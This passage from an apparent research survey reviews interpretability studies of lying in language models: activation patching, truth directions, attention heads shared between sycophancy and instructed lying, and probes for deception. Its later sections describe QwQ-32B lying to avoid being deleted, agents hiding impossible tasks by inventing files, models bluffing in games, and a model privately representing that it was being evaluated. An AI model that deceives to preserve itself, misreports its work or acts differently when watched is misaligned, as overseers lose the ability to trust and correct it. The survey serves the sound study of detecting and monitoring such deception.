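| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, and swapping the whole activation slightly helps the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's 3,072 hidden numbers pass through a matrix that outputs only 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

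The residual stream is less exposed to this problem, because everything earlier components contribute at a token position passes through it. No part of the stream was disconnected from all later components, so the comparison in the table instead removes the part that the name-mover heads don't read.

Computing an honesty direction as the average difference in the residual stream between honest and lying runs gives further protection, because a dormant part doesn't differ between the runs and so drops out of the average. A swap along such a direction moves the average lying activation exactly to the average honest one, which is close to states the model produces by itself. Trained vectors, such as those that span Yu and colleagues' cones, lack this protection. Steering with them can change the output just by adding a dormant direction, without any disconnected part. One should therefore check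 that the projection onto a trained vector differs between ordinary honest and lying runs.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that only partly affect later components, so even a direction that describes the computation correctly can have a large disconnected part.

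Their main example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 the supposedly illusory one. Swapping the value along either direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then removed the disconnected part of the faithful direction, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase, so the faithful direction seemed to fail the test.

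This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues describe a test that swaps along the line through the remaining part. This requires rescaling that part to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, whereas Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger.

Their doubt about the test is still justified for this network, because the illusory direction also passes after rescaling. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects it, and both candidates reduce to that direction once the disconnected part is removed. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. Makelov and colleagues noted that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two roles. GPT-2's MLP has many outputs, and the test does distinguish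 between directions in it.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar results. Patching in the MLP changed 4% of answers, and patching in the residual stream changed 70%. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a large reduction in the logit difference can reflect a trivial change in the model's output. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. This objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the average logit difference was about 3.5. A component can also matter even if patching it alone doesn't reverse the answer.

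Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in factual recall, where a direction could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. This criticism is fair for that experiment, but not for the one with names, which was tested on new names and sentence patterns.

Researchers still disagree about whether a direction counts as part of the model's computation if it takes effect only after an intervention. Wu and colleagues would call finding such a direction a discovery about latent causal structure. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output. But a claim that a direction stands for lying is about runs in which the model lies without intervention, so the original warning still applies to it. The two sides overlap, since Atticus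 Geiger co-wrote the reply and is also an author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### Why a direction belongs to a layer

A direction can also change its meaning between layers. The factuality directions that Yang and colleagues computed for honest and lying runs are parallel in the early layers, then become perpendicular and finally nearly opposite in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between them starts to fall at about layer 9.

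They measured this rotation by the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The drop can be at most 2, and it averaged 1.45 over 148 ways of telling the model to lie. To see how large a drop chance would produce, they shuffled the labels "true" and "false" 10,000 times, and the shuffled labels almost never gave one as large. When the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion, the drop was 1.16, but 63% of the shuffles gave a drop at least as large, so it could easily have arisen by chance. In the task about another person's viewpoint, the drop was 1.40 and clearly above chance.

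The rotation was weaker in runs where the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. The drop averaged 1.03 in these runs, although they came from only six prompts.

A rotation of this kind doesn't require the model to turn any vector. If the stream contains perpendicular vectors b for the truth value and a for the coming answer, the two directions are b + a in honest runs and b − a in lying runs, and their cosine is

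(|b|² − |a|²) / (|b|² + |a|²)

This is 0.8 when b is three times as long as a, 0 when they are equally long, and −0.8 when a is three times as long as b. The measured direction therefore rotates if the model adds more and more information about its coming answer, even when its representation of truth stays the same.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the heads that produce the lie also produce the rotation. In honest runs, the patches to middle-layer heads that changed the answer also made the direction rotate as it does in lying runs. Both effects grew as they patched more of the top-ranked heads, while patching random heads caused almost no change in either the answer or the direction.

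They rightly conclude that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. If a patch makes the model prepare the opposite answer, *a* changes sign, and the measured direction turns as a result. To test whether the rotation itself matters, one would have to leave the heads unpatched, swap the projection in the layers where the rotation occurs, and see whether the answer changes.

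Because of the rotation, a "truth direction" also has to be specified by layer. In an early layer of a lying run, adding the vector for "true" should make the model say "False", because later layers will reverse it. In a late layer, the direction computed from honest runs mostly represents the answer the model is about to give, so adding it should make the model say "True". This would explain why many of Campbell and colleagues' late-layer probes failed on lying runs. *Can LLMs Lie?* avoids part of this problem by computing a vector for each layer, but directional ablation often removes the same vector at every layer, as if its meaning never changed.

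Failed lies, where the model is told to lie but answers truthfully, also help to separate an instruction to lie from an actual lie. Yang and colleagues computed one direction from honest runs and successful lies, and another from successful and failed lies. Failed lies looked like successful lies on the first direction and like honest runs on the second. A vector computed from honest and lying prompts may therefore mainly represent the instruction. A classifier using projections onto these two directions and the direction from true and false statements distinguished honest runs, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, and with 77% accuracy on unseen instructions, where chance is 33%.

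### New topics, negated statements and other formats

Transfer tests show how far a meaning extends. If a direction found on statements about cities works on statements about animals, it isn't specific to cities. Negated statements are a harder test, for a reason that a model from Bürger and colleagues makes clear. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* uses it in this form:

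x = μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, and τ is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The polarity p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for statements with "not". The vector g is a general direction, and q is a direction whose sign depends on the polarity. Under an honest prompt, τ is also the truth value, so true and false statements differ along g + q if affirmative and along g − q if negated.

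If g and q are perpendicular and equally long, these two directions are also perpendicular, and a direction found from affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If q is still perpendicular to g but twice as long, the cosine between the two directions is −0.6, and the direction from affirmative statements mostly labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Averaging over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements recovers g. Truth takes up more than one dimension here in a different sense from the cones, where every direction is supposed to have the same effect.

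The study tested whether probes trained on affirmative and negated statements also worked on less uniform factual claims and on statements joined by "and" or "or". The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers on these kinds of statement.

| Statements | Told to be truthful | Told to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 97.1 | 10.3 |
| Negated | 92.9 | 32.4 |
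| Joined by "and" | 95.4 | 24.7 |
| Joined by "or" | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| Varied claims (CommonClaim) | 77.0 | 29.7 |

The "or" statements can't be used to study lies in this model because it can't judge them even when told to be truthful. Before running a transfer test, researchers should confirm that the model answers the new questions correctly under the truthful prompt and falsely under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B fails the second part of this check, since it still got 92% of the affirmative statements right when told to deceive.

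The probes transferred fairly well. In Llama, they were most accurate on the new statements at layer 16, two layers later than on the simple ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe based on g stayed accurate from about layer 21 on, while an ordinary probe's accuracy fluctuated. But the researchers trained separate probes for the truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. Under a single prompt, the answer and the truth value nearly determine each other whenever the model complies, so an accurate probe could be detecting either one.

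Their comparison of the prompts is more informative about the instruction. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation by combining a few features from a large dictionary, and averaged the features over whole datasets. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so ordinary differences in wording can't account for the shift. Individual features also changed. At layer 16, one of the most affected was active almost only under the truthful prompt. The study included no interventions, so these features may reflect the instruction without helping the model follow it.

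Changing the answer format is the best way to rule out that the direction stands for the answer token itself. The experimenter can randomly assign the letters A and B to "true" and "false" for each question, or ask for the name of a capital instead of a verdict. If a vector for "be honest" raises accuracy in all of these formats, it can't stand for the word "True". If it works only when the choice is between "True" and "False", it may stand for little more than the word "True".

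## Does the same circuit serve other kinds of false answer?

Most patching studies of lying instruct the model to give a false answer. Models also give false answers to agree with a mistaken user, to reach a goal, or because they lack the right information. If the same attention heads produced several of these kinds of false answer, a circuit found by instructing a model to lie would also help explain false answers outside true/false quizzes.

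Pandey studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer, and looked for shared heads in twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Largely the same heads responded to a user's mistake as to any false statement. In most models, these heads overlapped less with the heads for instructed lying.

### Comparing heads across three tasks

Each task compares two sets of prompts:

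| Task | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A user suggests a wrong answer to a quiz question and asks if it is correct | The user suggests the right answer |
| Judging statements | The model has to say whether a false statement is true or false | The statement is true |
| Instructed lying | The prompt tells the model to lie and assert a given wrong answer | The prompt asks for a truthful answer |

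Pandey calls the middle task "factual lying", although the model only judges a statement and may well judge it correctly.

For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output at the last token differed between the two sets. In a model with N heads, Pandey compared the top √N from each ranking, because two unrelated rankings would then share about one head (√N × √N / N = 1). Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for judging statements. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The two tasks used different questions, so heads tied to particular names or facts can't explain the overlap.

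General-purpose heads account for some of the overlap. When Pandey replaced the judging task in Gemma-2-2B with one that didn't involve correctness, the two top-15 lists still shared 5 heads.

The next table gives the percentage of top sycophancy heads that were also top heads for the other two tasks, in the seven models where Pandey tested instructed lying.

| Model | Judging statements | Instructed lying |
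|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 74 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72 | 62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71 | 36 |

The overlap with instructed lying is lower, though still at least five times what chance would give. The gap between the columns is probably due to what each test compares. The tests for sycophancy and for judging statements both compare a wrong claim with a right one, so any head that responds to wrong claims will rank high in both. The test for instructed lying compares two instructions. The high numbers in the first column are therefore good evidence that models reuse the same heads to detect errors, but much weaker evidence about lying.

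Patching the heads one at a time is a more direct test, and its results varied more between models. The top-15 lists for sycophancy and judging statements shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the ranking that takes less compute gave an overlap of 21 heads out of 32. Three is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance.

Pandey also used path patching to measure the effects of individual connections. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, these effects correlated at more than 0.97 between each pair of tasks, though a few strong connections can produce a correlation this high even if the effects of hundreds of weak ones are unrelated. In Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey measured only direct effects on the output. The shared heads in that model restored about 2,200 times as much of the difference between runs as other heads for sycophancy, and 1,700 times as much for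 judging statements, but only 6 times as much for instructed lying. Other heads evidently contribute more when the prompt asks for a lie.

### Silencing the shared heads

In Gemma-2-2B, setting the shared heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads must therefore normally reduce agreement rather than produce it, as a signal that the user is wrong would. Pandey concludes that the model detects the error through these heads, and that later components are responsible when it agrees anyway.

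The experiment gives better evidence that an error signal exists than that it is present when the model gives in. The ranking compares wrong claims with right ones, whatever the model answered. Gemma-2-2B resisted the wrong claim in 72% of cases, so the average could mostly reflect those cases, and the signal could be weak in the other 28%. Pandey used the logit lens to look at the two groups separately. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between them peaked at layer 19 of 26 and shrank by more than half by the final layer. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak, so the evidence for a late override comes from small models.

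Zeroing the heads might also just make the model more inclined to say yes, which could leave its accuracy steady. Suppose that before zeroing, the model accepts 60% of true statements and 22% of false ones, so its accuracy is (60 + 78) / 2 = 69%. If zeroing raises those rates to 95% and 55%, its accuracy is (95 + 45) / 2 = 70%. Ruling this out would require separate figures for true and false statements, and the rate at which the model agrees with users who are right.

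When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in six models, five became more sycophantic, but Qwen3-8B's sycophancy fell from 100% to 39%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on judging statements was 50% before and after, no better than chance, so that test can't show whether the heads matter for its knowledge. When all heads except one shared head were ablated in Phi-4, its sycophancy rate was 41%, compared with 1% in the intact model. An error signal alone shouldn't produce agreement, but a model with one working attention head is so far from normal that this result is hard to interpret.

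Some of the shared heads may also do a different job, passing on an answer supplied in the prompt. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used patching to study multiple-choice questions with a cue, such as a suggested answer, and found a small set of heads in the middle and late layers that carry the cue to the output. Pandey's prompts for sycophancy and for instructed lying both supply a wrong answer, so such heads could account for part of the overlap between the heads used in the two cases.

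### Opinions, retraining and model size

When a model agrees with an opinion, where no answer is wrong, it uses many of the same heads but a nearly perpendicular direction. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks (sycophancy, judging statements and opinions) had small and inconsistent effects. In Llama-3.3-70B, agreement fell 6.5 percentage points from 27%, while in Gemma-2-2B the logit difference moved towards agreement. A head can therefore rank high for two tasks without doing the same thing in both.

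The shared heads also persist when further training changes the behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Pandey found that sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5% between the two versions, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. The newer model had more room to rise, but its increase was also larger as a share of the possible maximum (28%, compared with 17% in the older model).

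In a controlled version of this comparison, Pandey trained two small models to prefer answers that correct the user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained to detect users' mistakes transferred to false statements about as well as it had before the training. The training changed only a small set of added weights in the attention layers, so it may have been too limited to reorganise the models much.

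Pandey describes the circuit as masked rather than removed. But if the heads detect errors, one would expect them to survive, because a model needs to detect a mistake to correct it. The heads also seem to exist before post-training. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7 of the top 15 heads were shared. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reports the same for its cue heads, but it bases this on where the heads attend and did not patch single heads in base models.

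Pandey calls the shared heads sufficient but not necessary in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, where patching them worked but averaging them didn't. "Sufficient" is too strong, since patching restored only about 13% of the difference between runs.

### Probes that fail on sycophancy

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much less in common between sycophancy and other falsehoods. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.

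They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie only if the model gave up its original answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a run that had the same question and user, but where the user favoured a different answer and the model kept its own.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a common direction exists, although training on a single kind of falsehood doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions at every level of generality coexist, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for only one kind of truth.

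Steering Llama-3.1-8B with the general direction did not help it favour right answers. On 1,024 factual questions, the general direction lowered the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one by 0.07, while directions specific to one kind of truth raised it by 0.05 on average. Both effects are tiny. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer by only about 1.05. The test also favours the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data.

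Ying and colleagues also show that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes detect the same thing. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and the cosine treats them all alike. They weight it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations:

cos(v, w; Σ) = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

The probes v = (1, 3, 0) and w = (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 1/10 = 0.1. If the activations have three independent coordinates with variances of 100, 1 and 1, the weighted cosine is 100/109 = 0.92, because both probes give the same weight to the coordinate with nearly all the variance. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Pandey's claim that opinions have a separate direction rests on ordinary cosines, so the comparison would be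 worth repeating with weighted ones.

Pandey tries to reconcile the two studies. A probe trained on users' mistakes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey argues that ordinary probes also pick up features specific to each task, while a difference of means captures only what the tasks share. But Pandey's appendix describes the probe that scored 0.83 as an ordinary logistic regression on the whole residual stream, the kind that Ying and colleagues used.

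The studies' different definitions of sycophancy better explain the disagreement. Pandey's probe learns to distinguish wrong claims from right ones, so it unsurprisingly detects false statements. The probe for sycophantic lies in Ying and colleagues' study distinguishes cases where the model gives in from cases where it holds firm. Both results would be correct if a model had one mechanism that detects errors and another that controls whether it acts on them, which it could.

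Post-training seems to widen the separation. Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, against 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This is compatible with Pandey's finding that the heads stay the same, because those heads can write along different directions after training.

### Lies that nobody requested

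A model that lies readily on instruction may rarely lie otherwise. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared how often models lied when the prompt told them to lie and when lying was merely useful. In one setting, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 88% of cases when instructed and 9% when not. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 86% and 53%. The instructed prompts also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the whole difference.

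Researchers have much less evidence about false answers that models give without being told to. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), most studies of strategic deception, in which a model deceives to reach a goal, prompt the model to deceive or strongly guide it toward doing so.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the rotation they had found in instructed lying also appears when a model lies while playing a role. In one scenario, the model plays a salesperson who wants to earn more commission, and nothing in the prompt tells it to deceive. It sometimes overstates the product's quality and sometimes answers truthfully. The factuality direction rotated in this scenario as well.

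They also applied their classifier for successful lies, failed lies and honest runs to the role-plays, and trained a second classifier on the role-plays. The corresponding classes in the role-plays were lies, truthful answers given in the role, and answers given under an instruction to be honest.

| Trained on | Accuracy on instructed lying | Accuracy on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | 90% | 68% |
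| Role-play | 76% | 82% |

Yang and colleagues compare these results with a chance level of 33%. A stricter baseline is a classifier that recognises only the honest instruction and guesses between the other two classes. It would score 67% if the classes were equally large, so the 68% in the table may not reflect any ability to recognise a lie. The 76% in the opposite direction is better evidence that the two settings have something in common.

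Hallucination served as a contrast, because a model that lacks the right answer can't reverse it. For hallucinated answers, the activations had no clear factuality direction and formed curves in the later layers.

This comparison has two weaknesses. It compares questions the model usually gets wrong with different questions it usually gets right, whereas the lying experiments keep the questions the same. Also, an answer counts as a hallucination only if the model gets the question wrong at least eight times out of ten, and random guessing would meet that criterion on only 5.5% of true/false questions. The model therefore probably gets many of these questions wrong because it has the fact wrong or prefers one answer, rather than simply because it lacks the information. Even so, the contrast supports the idea that an instructed lie begins with the right answer. Yang and colleagues patched heads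 only in instructed lying, so their experiments don't show whether the same heads act in the sales role-play, or whether patching them would leave hallucinations unchanged.

### Does a direction from instructed lying transfer?

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) is the most direct test so far, and it uses probes and steering. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario with a stated fact and a user's question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, and others only gave it a reason to deceive. Luikham computed separate directions for fabrication (stating something false) and omission (leaving out the relevant fact) in each setting, then added or subtracted them in both settings. Another language model rated each answer for deception from 0 to 100.

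| Prompts steered | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Reason to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Told to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | – | 37.8 | – |
| Told to be honest (fabrication direction) | 0.0 | – | 78.3 | – | 22.4 |

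The direction computed from instructed deception transferred well, reducing spontaneous omission almost as much as the direction computed from spontaneous omission itself. Transfer the other way was weaker. The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so Luikham also counted how many of its fabrications became honest. The instructed direction changed 97% of them and the spontaneous direction 86%, which is consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 cases. Random vectors changed 35%, so a good part of the effect does not depend on using a particular direction.

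Detection showed the opposite asymmetry. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was right 98% of the time on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception was right 89% of the time on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous examples. Probes trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty failed on spontaneous examples, labelling most of the deceptive answers honest.

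Luikham found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the two directions when computing them from the answer's tokens, but almost zero at the last token of the prompt. In the spontaneous setting, a probe at that last token was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Apparently it was not yet settled at that point whether the model would deceive. Patching studies of instructed lying usually measure activations at or near the end of the prompt, and a study that measured there could miss spontaneous deception altogether.

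This result gives some support to the idea of a shared mechanism, but it comes from one model, in scenarios that another model wrote. Steering also only shows that two directions lead to similar answers, which could happen through different heads.

A single linear direction is also unlikely to capture all deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) removed one direction after another from the activations, and probes could still detect some of the deception, which suggests that its representation is partly distributed.

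### Reasoning models and agents

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They gave the model a fact and told it that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and kept in operation if it lied. The model lied about at least 60% of the statements in each of six topics. They computed a vector from the differences between activations with and without the threat, and a detector based on this vector was 89% accurate. They then replaced the threat with a statement that the model could choose to lie or be honest. The model never lied under this prompt until they added the vector in layers 39 to 55, which made it lie 40% of the time.

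This test may be closer to instructed lying than to strategic deception. The threat is effectively an instruction to lie, and the vector may partly represent the threat. In one steered run, the model's written reasoning included the conclusion that the user wanted it to lie. The researchers acknowledge that they did not identify which components are responsible.

Merrill and Srivastava patched attention heads in reasoning models that had not been told to deceive. They took a stretch of reasoning from just before the model committed to deceiving and continued it with either a deceptive sentence or an honest one. Then they inserted activations from the honest continuation while the model processed the deceptive one, and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They selected the heads using a card game in which players can bluff about their cards, and tested them in four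 other situations, including a used-car sale.

| Model | Heads selected | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 8.3% |

Patching these heads made the deceptive sentence 46% to 75% less likely in the card game and 31% to 77% less likely in the other situations. Patching random heads usually made it less than 15% less likely. Activations from any other sentence could make the original words less likely, so Merrill and Srivastava also inserted activations from unrelated deceptive sentences. These had a weaker effect in every model, which suggests that the honest content matters.

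Making a deceptive sentence less likely doesn't guarantee a more honest answer, since the model can tell the same lie in other words. Steering R1-Distill Qwen-7B at the selected heads for 50 tokens, then letting it continue freely, reduced the rate of deception only from 63% to 52%. This is good evidence that different kinds of goal-driven deception share some heads. The study didn't compare these heads with the ones behind instructed lying, so it remains unclear whether they are the same.

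In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-14B as an agent, working through tasks in many steps with tools. The tasks were impossible to complete, for example because of a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem or hide it, for instance by inventing the file. The researchers averaged activations over the steps before the agent first did either, and used them to predict which it would do. The AUROC was 0.89 with all of these steps and 0.90 without the last seven. It was at chance (0.51) with only the first step and reached 0.80 with the first ten. The outcome therefore became predictable gradually, well before the agent said anything false.

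They then steered runs that the detector had flagged, using the average difference between honest and deceptive runs. Of the deceptive runs they selected, 56% ended honestly. Luikham's random vectors turned 35% of fabrications honest, so the 56% needs to be compared with the effect of random steering.

### Why patching rarely reaches these cases

Patching has identified attention heads involved in lying when a model is instructed to lie. No published study appears to have patched those same heads while a model deceives for a goal of its own or one implied by its role. Three requirements of the method make such a test difficult.

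Patching needs access to the weights, or at least to the activations, so outsiders can't apply it to most of the strongest models.

Patching also needs two matched runs. For instructed lying, the experimenter creates them by changing the instruction. When deception is spontaneous, the same prompt can lead to an honest or a deceptive answer because the model samples its words at random. The two runs have identical activations until the first word that differs, so copying activations between them before that point does nothing. After that, the runs contain different words and soon differ in length, so there is no obvious way to match their positions. Merrill and Srivastava solved this for one sentence at a time by starting two sentences from the same point. In an agent's run, the two versions may also call different tools and receive different results.

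Finally, a logit difference requires a short answer with a known alternative. The honesty of a long answer or a finished task depends on the whole text, so measuring it requires generating many continuations and judging each one. Testing each of the 784 heads in R1-Distill Qwen-7B at 100 points in the reasoning, with 50 continuations per point, would take 3.9 million continuations. Patching every head on 100 true/false statements takes only 78,400 short runs.

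### What laboratories use activations for

Laboratories mostly read activations rather than patch them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that turns activations into text. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a review of recent research, the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used this method and found that the model sometimes represented that it was being evaluated without stating this in its output.

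Probes can also detect misuse, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published similar designs for such probes. These probes need almost no extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, and combining them with a separate classifier can reduce compute and errors.

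Neither use requires a circuit for lying or shows that the information it reads affects the answer. Pandey estimates that a usable monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 and few false alarms, and presents the shared heads as a research tool rather than a lie detector. Knowing where these heads are also creates a risk, because anyone with the model's weights could silence them to make it more sycophantic.
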